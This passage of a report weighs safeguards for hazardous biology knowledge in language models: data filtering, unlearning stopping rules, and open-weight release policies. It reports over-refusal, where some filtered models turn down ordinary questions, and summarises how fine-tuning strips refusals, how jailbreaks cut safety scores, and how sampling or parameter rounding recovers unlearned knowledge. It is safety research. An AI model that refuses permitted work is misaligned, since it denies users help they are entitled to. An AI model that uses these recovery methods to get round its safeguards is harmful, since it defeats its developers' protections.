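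That average covers large differences between virus families. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, retroviruses (the family that includes HIV) accounted for over three quarters of the loss. Filtering barely changed how well the model predicted the effects of mutations in the influenza family. A developer worried about pandemic flu could therefore have removed every viral protein and seen a substantial average effect, yet barely affected the capability it meant to reduce. The filter was also cheap to undo, at under $80 of computing for the largest model.

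The type of filter can also affect refusals. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on token-filtered data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer that measured only the model's knowledge after filtering would have missed this loss of legitimate use.

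### What developers have disclosed

By August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from training data. *Deep Ignorance* reported that none of the developers it reviewed gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Anthropic published a filtering experiment the same month, in which it gave a threshold but not the share of data removed, and didn't say whether any released Claude model used the filter.

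Outsiders can learn very little from a threshold alone. Anthropic's 0.939 and the 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* come from different classifiers, so the higher number doesn't show that Anthropic's filter is more lenient. The share of data removed is more informative, especially when reported with recall on real documents and scores for neighboring subjects. Some developers of biological models at least name the categories they exclude, so anyone can check whether their own field falls within one. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

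### What is lost virology worth?

Damage to neighboring subjects can barely change a model's score on a general test. Virology is one of the 57 topics in MMLU. If every topic counted equally, a model whose virology score fell from 50% to the level of guessing would lose only 0.4 points overall. That is smaller than most differences between the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

In *DETER*, removing the most medical 20% of training tokens slightly improved the models' predictions of ordinary text. But it raised their error on biology exam questions by roughly a quarter to a third as much as it raised their error on medical ones.

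Researchers also disagree about whether to count lost virology knowledge as a loss of useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their general-knowledge scores because it overlaps with the hazardous questions, which include a category for dual-use virology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) counts virology as useful knowledge that a model should keep. The same wrong answer about a virus could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. The method in *Mark, Don't Erase* leaves hazardous sentences in the training data and puts a marker before each one, so that the model can learn the subject and still refuse dangerous questions. Marking preserves more knowledge for researchers, but a jailbreak may still extract what the model has learned, as Chen and colleagues warn about similar methods.

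A developer can estimate how much legitimate use a filter would lose by testing the model on the tasks virologists bring to it. Suppose users send a hosted model 200,000 harmless virology tasks a year, and filtering its training data cuts the share it completes from 60% to 40%. The filter then causes 40,000 more failed tasks. Suppose the model also receives 100 misuse requests, a classifier blocks 95 of them, and the filter makes the answers to 60% of the remaining 5 useless. The filter then prevents 3 harmful answers. If each harmful answer is as bad as 10,000 failed tasks, the harm prevented is equivalent to 30,000 failed tasks, which is less than the 40,000 the filter causes. Without the classifier, the filter would prevent 60 harmful answers, equivalent to 600,000 failed tasks, and its benefit would exceed the loss.

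Legitimate users lose less from filtering if the developer can give them the removed knowledge in another way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use papers that only trusted users can search. The model's ability to use information in its prompt then becomes an advantage, at least while the provider controls access.

Training a separate model for each level of access would also work, but the cost grows with every level. Roland and colleagues instead build on the removable parameters of Shilov and colleagues, and give each sensitive subject its own module. A provider could leave the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and remove it for the public. In their tests on an 800-million-parameter model, this nearly matched five separately filtered models for the training cost of one. It also worked better than filtering when half the data was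 unlabeled. The modular model learned the forbidden subjects only as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, while filtering let through as much as an ordinary model learns after 85%. They have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

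## When should unlearning stop?

A developer should stop unlearning when the loss of useful knowledge from further training would outweigh the benefit of the extra forgetting. That point is hard to find because unlearning often damages knowledge of subjects that standard tests barely cover, and knowledge that seems to be gone can come back.

### The settings that fix the operating point

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, combine the two goals of unlearning in the objective

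L = L_F + α·L_R,

which training makes as small as possible. L_F is high while the model still has the unwanted knowledge, and L_R rises as the model drifts from its original behavior on harmless text. In the formula given earlier, a larger λ put more weight on forgetting. Here a larger α puts more weight on preserving everything else.

No single α suits every model. When Atil and colleagues removed toxic language from four models of similar size, they let an algorithm adjust α during training. The final α was 0.41 for one model and 78 for another. A developer that copies α from a published study could therefore end up far from the operating point it expected.

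The number of training steps matters too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, started with a model that had memorized facts about fictional authors. They used gradient ascent, which simply trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and included no retain loss. The scores below measure how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match:

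| Steps | Facts to forget | Facts to keep | Forgetting per unit of loss since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.991 | |
| 12 | 0.808 | 0.967 | 7.6 |
| 24 | 0.563 | 0.807 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 0.473 | 0.709 | 0.9 |
| 48 | 0.426 | 0.649 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 0.424 | 0.640 | 0.2 |

After step 24, the model lost useful facts faster than unwanted ones. The ratio of unwanted to useful facts lost was best at step 12, but by then the model had forgotten little. A developer can save a copy of the model every few steps and choose among the copies afterward. Measuring the trade-off curve this way takes much less compute than measuring it for data filtering.

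How much useful knowledge a model loses for a given amount of forgetting depends on what is in the forget set. When Kim and colleagues added facts to the forget set that the model had never learned, the probability it gave to correct answers about other authors after 60 steps was 0.41 instead of 0.66, while the probability it gave to the unwanted answers was almost the same (0.29 instead of 0.31). When unwanted facts were left out of the forget set, they faded only about as much as the facts the model was supposed to keep, even though they concerned the same people as the facts in the forget set.

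### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for unlearning hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote its four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous details, they asked about facts that are precursors, neighbors or components of hazardous knowledge. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the version presented at a conference that year had 3,668. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

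The conference paper also presented a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU changes the model's internal activity, the list of numbers M(t) that it computes for each token t. A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference. In Atil and colleagues' notation, the two losses, averaged over the documents in each set, are

L_F = Σ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² on hazardous text, and

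L_R = Σ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² on harmless text.

The vector u is a random direction, and c sets how far training pushes the activity along it. When the topic is hazardous, the later parts of the model receive something close to noise. The second loss keeps the activity on harmless text, usually Wikipedia articles, close to what it was before unlearning. The developer therefore has to choose c as well as α and the number of steps.

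In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li and colleagues report that RMU lowered WMDP scores while preserving general abilities in areas such as biology and computer science. They tried this only for biology and cybersecurity. They did no unlearning for chemistry because they were less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Researchers still judge new methods by their scores on WMDP and MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports a method that scores lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU.

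### When further forgetting must do damage

The condition that *How Hard Can It Be?* derives for unavoidable damage depends on two directions. At any moment, there is a direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases its error on the forget set fastest, and another that does the same for the retain set. Call them g_f and g_r. If they point almost the same way, a change that makes the model forget will usually also damage what it should keep. The paper measures this hardness by the dot product

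κ = g_r · g_f.

Suppose a developer requires each step to raise the error on the forget set by at least Q, limits the size of the step to R, and doesn't allow the error on the retain set to rise. No step can meet all three requirements when

κ > √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²),

where the double bars denote a vector's length. The condition is easier to picture as an angle. If Q is half the most forgetting that a step of size R could achieve, damage is unavoidable when g_f and g_r are within 30 degrees of each other. If Q is 80% of that maximum, damage is unavoidable within about 53 degrees. A developer that insists on faster forgetting therefore reaches this point sooner.

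The paper's algorithm checks before every step whether the condition is met, and stops once it is. In its experiments, hardness rose as unlearning went on, which left fewer directions that could satisfy both goals. One run stopped slightly after performance on the retain set began to fall, so the paper suggests stopping a little before the threshold.

The result applies to one small step and assumes that error changes linearly over that step. It doesn't prove that a whole unlearning run must do damage, because a slower pace or a different route might avoid it. The condition also uses the average error on the retain set, which can hold steady while the model gets worse at one subject, such as virology. The experiments used images and facts about fictional authors, so they don't show how soon a developer removing hazardous biology knowledge would reach the threshold.

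Even where the condition holds, a developer may have good reason to continue, if the remaining leakage would do more harm than the damage.

### Damage that standard tests miss

As with filtering, a model can lose much harmless knowledge while its general test scores barely change. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) examined a model that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU. Its MMLU score had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%. Ko and colleagues wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5 after unlearning, and 45.7% of the answers got the lowest grade. The model produced gibberish when asked how virology relates to other sciences.

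Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model couldn't answer. They kept 75 questions, and the unlearned model's answers to 98.7% of them got the lowest grade. This shows that large gaps exist but not how often a user would run into one, because the search selected for failures. The 45.7% is a better guide to the loss on neighboring subjects, since they wrote the questions behind that figure without looking at how the unlearned model answered.

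To see whether stopping earlier would help, Ko and colleagues compared checkpoints from another method, which they used to remove harmful answers about topics such as drugs and weapons:

| Step | Harmful answers | Average grade on related harmless questions | Grade on a general chat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The rule was to stop unlearning when harmful answers reached zero, which led to the choice of step 740. Between steps 400 and 600, harmful answers fell by 50 percentage points, while the grade on related questions fell by only about 0.1. Removing the last 4 percentage points of harmful answers lowered that grade by about 3.6. The forget set had only 50 examples, so those 4 points probably represent two answers. A model that gave harmful answers 4% of the time would have a 13% chance of giving none in a test of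 50, so zero harmful answers is weak evidence that no leakage remains.

Step 600 looks much better on these figures, but it also had failures. When the researchers searched for failures at each checkpoint, the average grade on the questions they found was 1.7 at step 400 and 1.3 at step 600. Results also varied widely between runs. Across three random seeds in one version of the experiment, the average grade on related questions after unlearning was 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. A developer therefore can't find a good stopping step in one run and reuse it in the next.

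Repairing the gaps afterward didn't work well. Training the model on the questions it had failed restored most of its grades on related harmless topics, but harmful answers rose to 10% with one training method and 90% with another. Ko and colleagues also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning three times. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but each new search found more gaps.

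Later studies found that unlearning does the most damage to retained data that resembles the forget set. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) compared unlearned models with models retrained without the deleted data, a common standard when the goal is to honor a legal right to erasure. For a simple linear model, it proved that the extra error on a retained example grows roughly with the square of its overlap with the deleted one. In a test on handwritten digits, deleting the nines did the most damage to the digits that the model represented most like nines.

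Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, found the same pattern in language models. They used gradient ascent to unlearn 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages, one set at a time. In one model, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4-fold on different subjects. Two gentler methods did far less damage, but it was still greatest on the forget set and least on different subjects.

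*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular unlearning method, negative preference optimization, on facts about famous people. The model's score on neighboring facts fell from 87.6 to 72.1, while its MMLU score fell only from 63.3 to 62.8. A developer tracking only MMLU would have seen almost no reason to stop unlearning.

### Leakage that direct questions miss

Tests of forgetting can also be misleading, because a model that fails to give Tom Cruise's nationality may still name the continent his country is on. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models with direct questions and six kinds of indirect ones. It also tried to recover the knowledge by sampling many answers, repeating key words from the question, and rounding the model's parameters to fewer digits, a common way to make models cheaper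 to run.

They define forget quality as

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before).

On general-knowledge questions, the unlearning method PALU reached a forget quality of 93.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, but the model kept only 49.9% of its original score on a reasoning test. RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but removed much less knowledge, and sampling recovered 73.5% of the direct answers that RMU had seemed to remove. No method did well on forgetting, resistance to recovery and reasoning at once.

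PALU's 93.0% may not hold for other questions. In the same study, its forget quality on the same model is 21.0% for direct questions and −26.0% for questions that apply a general rule to a particular case. The negative score means that accuracy on those questions rose. The results also cover only one setting of each method on each model. A gentler setting of PALU or a harsher one of RMU might have had a better balance.

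These results are less encouraging than those from 2024, when Li and colleagues found that neither probes nor adversarial prompts recovered what an early form of RMU had removed. The two studies tested different facts and attacks, so they don't directly conflict. But a developer that stops unlearning as soon as direct questions no longer elicit the forgotten answers may stop too early. It should measure leakage with indirect questions and recovery attempts too, and run these tests on the version of the model it will serve. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, just rounding the parameters restored 85.7% of the forgotten answers to direct questions.

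### Floors, ceilings and combined scores

A developer can choose a checkpoint by setting a utility floor, the minimum useful performance the model must keep, and picking the checkpoint with the least leakage among those that meet it. Xu and colleagues state their ideal objective this way, with a minimum τ for performance on the retain set. A developer can instead set a leakage ceiling, which limits the hazardous knowledge that may remain, and keep as much utility as possible within that limit. Ko and colleagues trained until no harmful answers remained, which amounts to a ceiling of zero. Both rules are versions of the Neyman–Pearson approach.

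A third option is to combine both errors into one number. Atil and colleagues' S-Unlearning score multiplies a forgetting score by a utility score, after adjusting both for guessing. On four-choice tests, with hazard accuracy A and general accuracy R, it works out as

S = [(1 − A)/0.75] × [(R − 0.25)/0.75],

with each bracket limited to between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a developer has two unlearned versions of a model:

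| | Hazard questions correct | General exam correct | S-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 60% | 0.22 |
| Model A | 40% | 58% | 0.35 |
| Model B | 28% | 50% | 0.32 |

A developer that requires at least 55% utility should choose model A, while one that allows at most 30% leakage should choose model B. Model A has the higher product score, but only because of how the formula weighs the two errors. Doubling the forgetting score always makes up for halving the utility score, whether the hazard is a minor scam or a pandemic.

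The expected-cost rule also accounts for the size of the harm. Suppose each point on a test corresponds to 1% of the matching requests, so that B fails an additional 12% of misuse requests and 8% of harmless ones compared with A. If one request in a million is misuse, B is the better choice only if answering a misuse request is more than about 670,000 times as bad as failing a harmless one. If one in a thousand is misuse, the figure is about 670. Real test scores won't convert into failed requests this neatly, but the developer has to state its assumptions to do the calculation.

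A product score usefully penalizes a model that has forgotten everything. Atil and colleagues' own method scored 0.00 for hazardous knowledge on one model, which happens when general accuracy falls to the level of guessing. But the four models scored between 0.27 and 0.30 before unlearning, so a score near 0.3 isn't evidence that unlearning helped. On two of the four models, RMU scored the same as no unlearning.

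Floors on retained performance are easier to defend if they cover the right subjects. The model in Xu and colleagues' test would meet a floor of 62 on MMLU but miss a floor of 80 on neighboring facts. A developer removing hazardous virology should therefore set separate floors for harmless virology, immunology and molecular biology. It can also set a ceiling on leaked harmful capability. If no checkpoint meets all the limits, the developer has to improve the method, relax a limit or give up on unlearning.

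Su and colleagues suggest predicting, before unlearning begins, how much a given forget set would damage performance on other text. They trained simple statistical models to do this. The best predictor was the distance between the forget set and the other text in a numerical representation of meaning. For subjects left out of training, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of up to 0.93. However, a separate comparison on one of the two models, apparently using the same procedure, gives correlations of only 0.54 to 0.59.

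Even a rough ranking could help a developer reject a risky forget set or add retain data for vulnerable subjects. It wouldn't show when to stop unlearning, and Su and colleagues don't intend it to replace testing the finished model. The predictions also require results from many earlier unlearning runs, and the study didn't test RMU.

### Reasons to use unlearning, or not

The safeguard descriptions from Anthropic and OpenAI discussed earlier don't settle whether either company has also used unlearning on a released model.

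Li and colleagues argue that providers of hosted models are well placed to use unlearning. A jailbreak can get past a model's training to refuse, but it can't extract knowledge that the model no longer has. Filtering the training data also removes knowledge, but customers who fine-tune a hosted model can put it back. A provider can run unlearning after that fine-tuning, before serving the model. Qian and colleagues' recovery results weaken the argument about jailbreaks, because they suggest that current methods often hide knowledge instead of removing it.

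The main argument against unlearning is that it reduces the model's abilities for every user. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may hurt defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. They therefore wrote mainly offensive questions for WMDP, so that developers wouldn't use it to remove protective knowledge such as biosafety procedures. They also suggest a form of trusted access, in which the public gets the unlearned model and approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, get the original.

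Unlearning is also harder to adjust than a classifier's threshold. If a provider finds that unlearning has damaged a model's knowledge of immunology, it has to return to an earlier checkpoint or repeat the process, then test for new gaps. For a hosted model, unlearning is therefore easiest to justify when classifiers still miss a lot of serious misuse and legitimate users need few of the subjects closely related to the hazardous one.

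## Should open-weight models have stricter operating points than hosted ones?

An open-weight model should often have stricter settings than a hosted one for safeguards that are hard to undo, such as data filtering. Stricter refusals are much less useful, because attackers can easily remove them while many honest users still have their requests refused. If neither method reduces a severe risk enough, the developer can host the model and keep the weights private.

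### What changes on release

A hosted provider's classifiers, account bans, identity checks and fallbacks don't cover a model that people run on their own computers. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that nobody can contain a model after release, because others can fine-tune it to get past its safeguards. The paper argues for tiered release instead of a choice between open and closed.

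Tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the company also hosts, give an idea of how much protection is lost without external guardrails. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, compares the model with and without them. DeepSeek paid for the study but had no control over its findings. Jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia ran its tests through an API, so the model still had its trained refusals even without guardrails, but an attacker with the weights can remove those too.

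The developer also stops seeing how people use the model and has to depend on outside reports, so it may never learn how often either error happens.

Some people use an open-weight model through a company that has built a product on it, and that company can add its own classifiers and choose its own thresholds. The original developer's settings matter most for people who run the weights with nothing added, a group that includes most serious attackers.

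### Refusals compared with missing knowledge

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, showed how easily extra training can remove a model's refusals. They rewarded OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss for answering unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general benchmarks held up. Only one person has to do this, because everyone else can download the altered copy. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models.

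The case for giving an open-weight model stricter refusals than a hosted one is weak. If a developer makes an open-weight model refuse twice as many borderline requests, attackers who use an uncensored copy won't be affected. Honest users of the official version will get more false refusals, and some may switch to the uncensored copy, which also answers the most dangerous requests. Moderate refusals still help with casual misuse, and businesses want a model that behaves sensibly by default.

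Harmful knowledge is harder to recover if it was filtered out of the training data, often harder than if the developer removed it later by unlearning. An attacker has to find suitable documents and train the model on them, although for the *Deep Ignorance* filter the computing would cost less than $100. A stricter filter therefore protects only against attackers who lack the skill, documents or patience to do this.

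That protection could also end suddenly if someone published a copy with the knowledge restored. This seems less likely than someone publishing an uncensored copy, because many people want a model that refuses less and few want one that knows more about dangerous pathogens. But a virology laboratory might restore the knowledge for its own work and share the result.

Honest users can also reverse a filter. A vaccine laboratory with an engineer can retrain an open-weight model on its own papers, which it usually can't do to the same extent with a hosted one. A student or a small clinic probably can't, so the loss of legitimate use from a strict filter falls mainly on honest users with few resources.

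### An invented comparison of how long errors last

Suppose that a strict setting prevents one harmful answer a month but makes 20,000 additional harmless tasks fail. A harmful answer is as bad as 10,000 failed tasks. A hosted provider fixes either kind of mistake after a month, while an open-weight model remains useful to attackers for 24 months. The last two columns of figures count everything in failed tasks:

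| Case | Leak lasts | Lost use lasts | Harm that strictness prevents | Use that strictness costs | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 1 month | 1 month | 10,000 | 20,000 | Loose |
| Open, with no later fix | 24 months | 24 months | 240,000 | 480,000 | Loose |
| Open, with a better version after 3 months | 24 months | 3 months | 240,000 | 60,000 | Strict |
| Open, with a better version, but 95% of attackers remove the safeguard | 24 months | 3 months | 12,000 | 60,000 | Loose |
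| Open, with a better version, but 40% of attackers remove the safeguard | 24 months | 3 months | 144,000 | 60,000 | Strict |
| Open, with a better version and 40% removal, but another open model offers the same help after 4 months | 4 months | 3 months | 24,000 | 60,000 | Loose |

A stricter setting becomes better when the developer can repair the lost legitimate use but not the leak. Honest users will switch to a better version, while attackers keep whichever version helps them most. A leak's permanence alone doesn't justify strictness. If both errors last 24 months, the harm and the lost use grow by the same factor, so a looser setting that was already better remains better.

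This depends on the developer having a more precise filter for the new version, or evidence that the harmful capability is less dangerous than previously thought. If the developer restores the lost tasks by relaxing the same filter, it also releases the harmful capability after a three-month delay.

The case where 95% of attackers remove the safeguard resembles refusals, and there the developer should change its method. The same strictness would be worthwhile in a filter that only 40% of attackers could reverse. In practice, a developer doesn't know these percentages and can't measure them after release because it can't see the attackers.

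Sometimes no filter setting makes publishing the weights worthwhile. Suppose that, even with the strict filter, open weights would give attackers five harmful answers a month that a hosted version would block. That makes 120 answers over 24 months. If each is as bad as 10,000 failed tasks, the total harm equals 1.2 million failed tasks. Publishing the weights is worthwhile only if local use, customization and research add enough benefit, beyond what a hosted version would provide, to outweigh that harm. If each harmful answer were as bad as a million failed tasks, the added benefit would have to outweigh 120 million failed tasks.

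A developer that is unsure can host the model first and publish the weights later. If open weights would provide 50,000 more completed tasks a month than hosting alone, a three-month delay loses 150,000 tasks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability which the hosted period would reveal, and that publishing the model would then do net harm equal to 3 million failed tasks. Waiting prevents an expected loss of 300,000 tasks, which is more than the delay loses. A hosted model needs this precaution less because the provider can withdraw it.

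### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It had filtered harmful material out of the training data with GPT-4o's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, and had cut the text from several biology datasets by about half.

Earlier developers of open models mostly measured how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to estimate the worst an attacker could do with the weights. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training tools on the larger model.

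For biology, they removed the model's refusals and trained it to use a web browser. They also trained it on biology questions, including the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, and on laboratory protocols containing mistakes that another model had inserted. On questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model scored above a human expert baseline. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols.

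OpenAI had judged its o3 model to be below the company's "High" level of biological capability. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In outside tests with SecureBio, the two performed about equally on average.

The training improved hacking ability even less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 security puzzles from student and other competitions, but it still scored below o3 on every test. Without hints, all the models failed every task in simulated networks. Removing refusals couldn't help because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools.

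OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either area. METR (2025), an independent AI evaluator, reviewed the testing method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The study gives little evidence that data filtering made gpt-oss safer. OpenAI trained o4-mini without the same cut in biology text, yet the two models scored about the same on biology after similar training to stop refusing. The cut apparently removed little knowledge, useful or dangerous, although the two models may differ in other ways. A small effect fits the evidence that removing part of a broad subject does less than removing nearly everything about a narrow one.

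Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Filtering training data does little about knowledge the model can look up. The *Deep Ignorance* models could similarly use a hazardous paper when someone put it in the prompt. Wallace and colleagues didn't train the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made it more dangerous. An attacker with better data or more elaborate software around the model might also have got further.

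### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI also assessed gpt-oss's marginal risk, meaning the danger it would add beyond what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of the three scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The altered version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest, and in the SecureBio tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with browsing.

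OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't substantially advance what was already available. If anything, the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they hadn't given the other models the same malicious training. But some of the tests were noisy, and test scores don't reflect how easy a model is to retrain or run.

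Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, for the same reason that L should include only uplift. But small increases in risk can add up when many developers use this argument in turn. If each release raised attackers' chance of success by a tenth over the best existing open model, seven releases would nearly double it, and each developer could truthfully say that its contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

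The choice of comparison matters more as open models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on long tasks, close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate of four months for general capability. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. If a similar lag held for hacking, open models would match it around January 2027.

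The gap between two models can vary widely by skill. In Amazon (2026), the announcement of the company's open-weight model Ergo, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Astra 77.9 to 71.2 on one coding benchmark but trails it 35.7 to 67.9 on a test of scientific work at the command line. A developer therefore can't infer its model's marginal risk in biology or hacking from the model's overall rank.

### What open-weight developers say they do

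DeepSeek's policy, published on December 3, 2026, is the most specific. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company now approves hosting and weight release separately, so permission to host a model doesn't include permission to release its weights. DeepSeek assigns each model a tier in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

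| Tier | Capability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of the risk against red lines, mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
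| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that every candidate for open release must be tested without the safeguards on DeepSeek's servers. This test is less demanding than OpenAI's unless DeepSeek also trains away the model's refusals, as an attacker would.

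DeepSeek's policy considers marginal risk but tries to limit the weaknesses of that measure. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek records both a model's marginal contribution to a risk and its cumulative one, which could help it notice a series of small increases. For L2 models, DeepSeek also prefers mitigations that continue to work after release, which favors safeguards in the weights over server-side filters. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability.

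A relative standard can still allow the release of a model with weak safeguards. Concordia found V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so the model would probably count as L1 in all of them. DeepSeek could then publish it under standard procedures, even though Concordia warned that its weak resistance to jailbreaks created risks in open-weight use and judged that the model made software flaws easier to exploit. If a careless rival published a much stronger model, DeepSeek's threshold for L2 would rise.

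DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. So outsiders may learn that a model had an adequate safety margin without learning how large it was.

Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, explaining that customers want to run models on their own hardware and customize them with their own data. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes the license as generous but not open-source. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take about 550 gigabytes of memory even at four bits each. That is too much for an ordinary laptop, so casual attackers would need to rent computing or find someone who hosts the model without safeguards. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025, Amazon had promised not to deploy models that crossed critical thresholds without adequate safeguards.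 The thresholds covered weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and automated AI research.

Meta, whose recent open-weight model is Muse Spark Open, set similar thresholds in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework. Meta said it would withhold a model that gave significant uplift toward a catastrophic outcome until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one that could uniquely enable such an outcome. Meta and Amazon base their thresholds on what a model would let an attacker do, while DeepSeek bases its tiers on comparisons with other models.

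The other large open-weight developers have focused more on testing or on tools for the businesses that use their models. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes testing the model with harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which measures the safety of the released version but not of versions that an attacker has modified. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight safety classifiers, the same year. The classifiers label content as safe, controversial or unsafe, and a business can adjust its operating point by choosing whether to block the controversial category. But an attacker who runs the model themselves can leave the classifier out.

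Mistral released its first model in 2023 with a note that it had no moderation mechanisms, and later offered a moderation classifier as a hosted service. This leaves safety settings largely to whoever deploys the model. These older documents don't show what settings Moonshot, Alibaba or Mistral chose for newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4 or Mistral Large 4.

Outside testing is becoming more common. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release. Such tests are most useful before the weights are public, when the developer can still change the filter or decide not to publish.

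### Government reports and advocates of open models

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights for the models then available, but to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. It judged models by marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the advice is better support for judging models by marginal risk than for leaving today's open weights unrestricted.

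The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the benefits of open-weight models for research and business, especially for people with fewer resources. It also says that developers can't recall open weights, that the safeguards on them are easier to remove, and that misuse outside monitored systems is harder to prevent or trace. The report doesn't recommend specific policies. These risks support more caution before release, but they don't show that more refusals would help.

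Mozilla makes the case for openness with examples of people who couldn't get what they needed from hosted services. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf on a phone with no signal. These are strong reasons to publish weights, but they don't justify weaker filtering of hazardous virology, because that filtering would barely affect a speech model or a leaf classifier.

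Cybersecurity is a harder case. DeepSeek argues that open weights let defenders run models locally and let the community build new safety tools. A security team that can't send unpatched code to an outside provider may need a local model. But to keep an open-weight model from helping attackers, a developer would have to remove knowledge of exploits that defenders also use. Unlike a hosted provider, it couldn't then restore that knowledge only for verified teams. It could publish a filtered model and offer the full version to verified users on its own servers, but that wouldn't help a team that has to keep its code in-house.

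## What do laws and regulators require of the choice?

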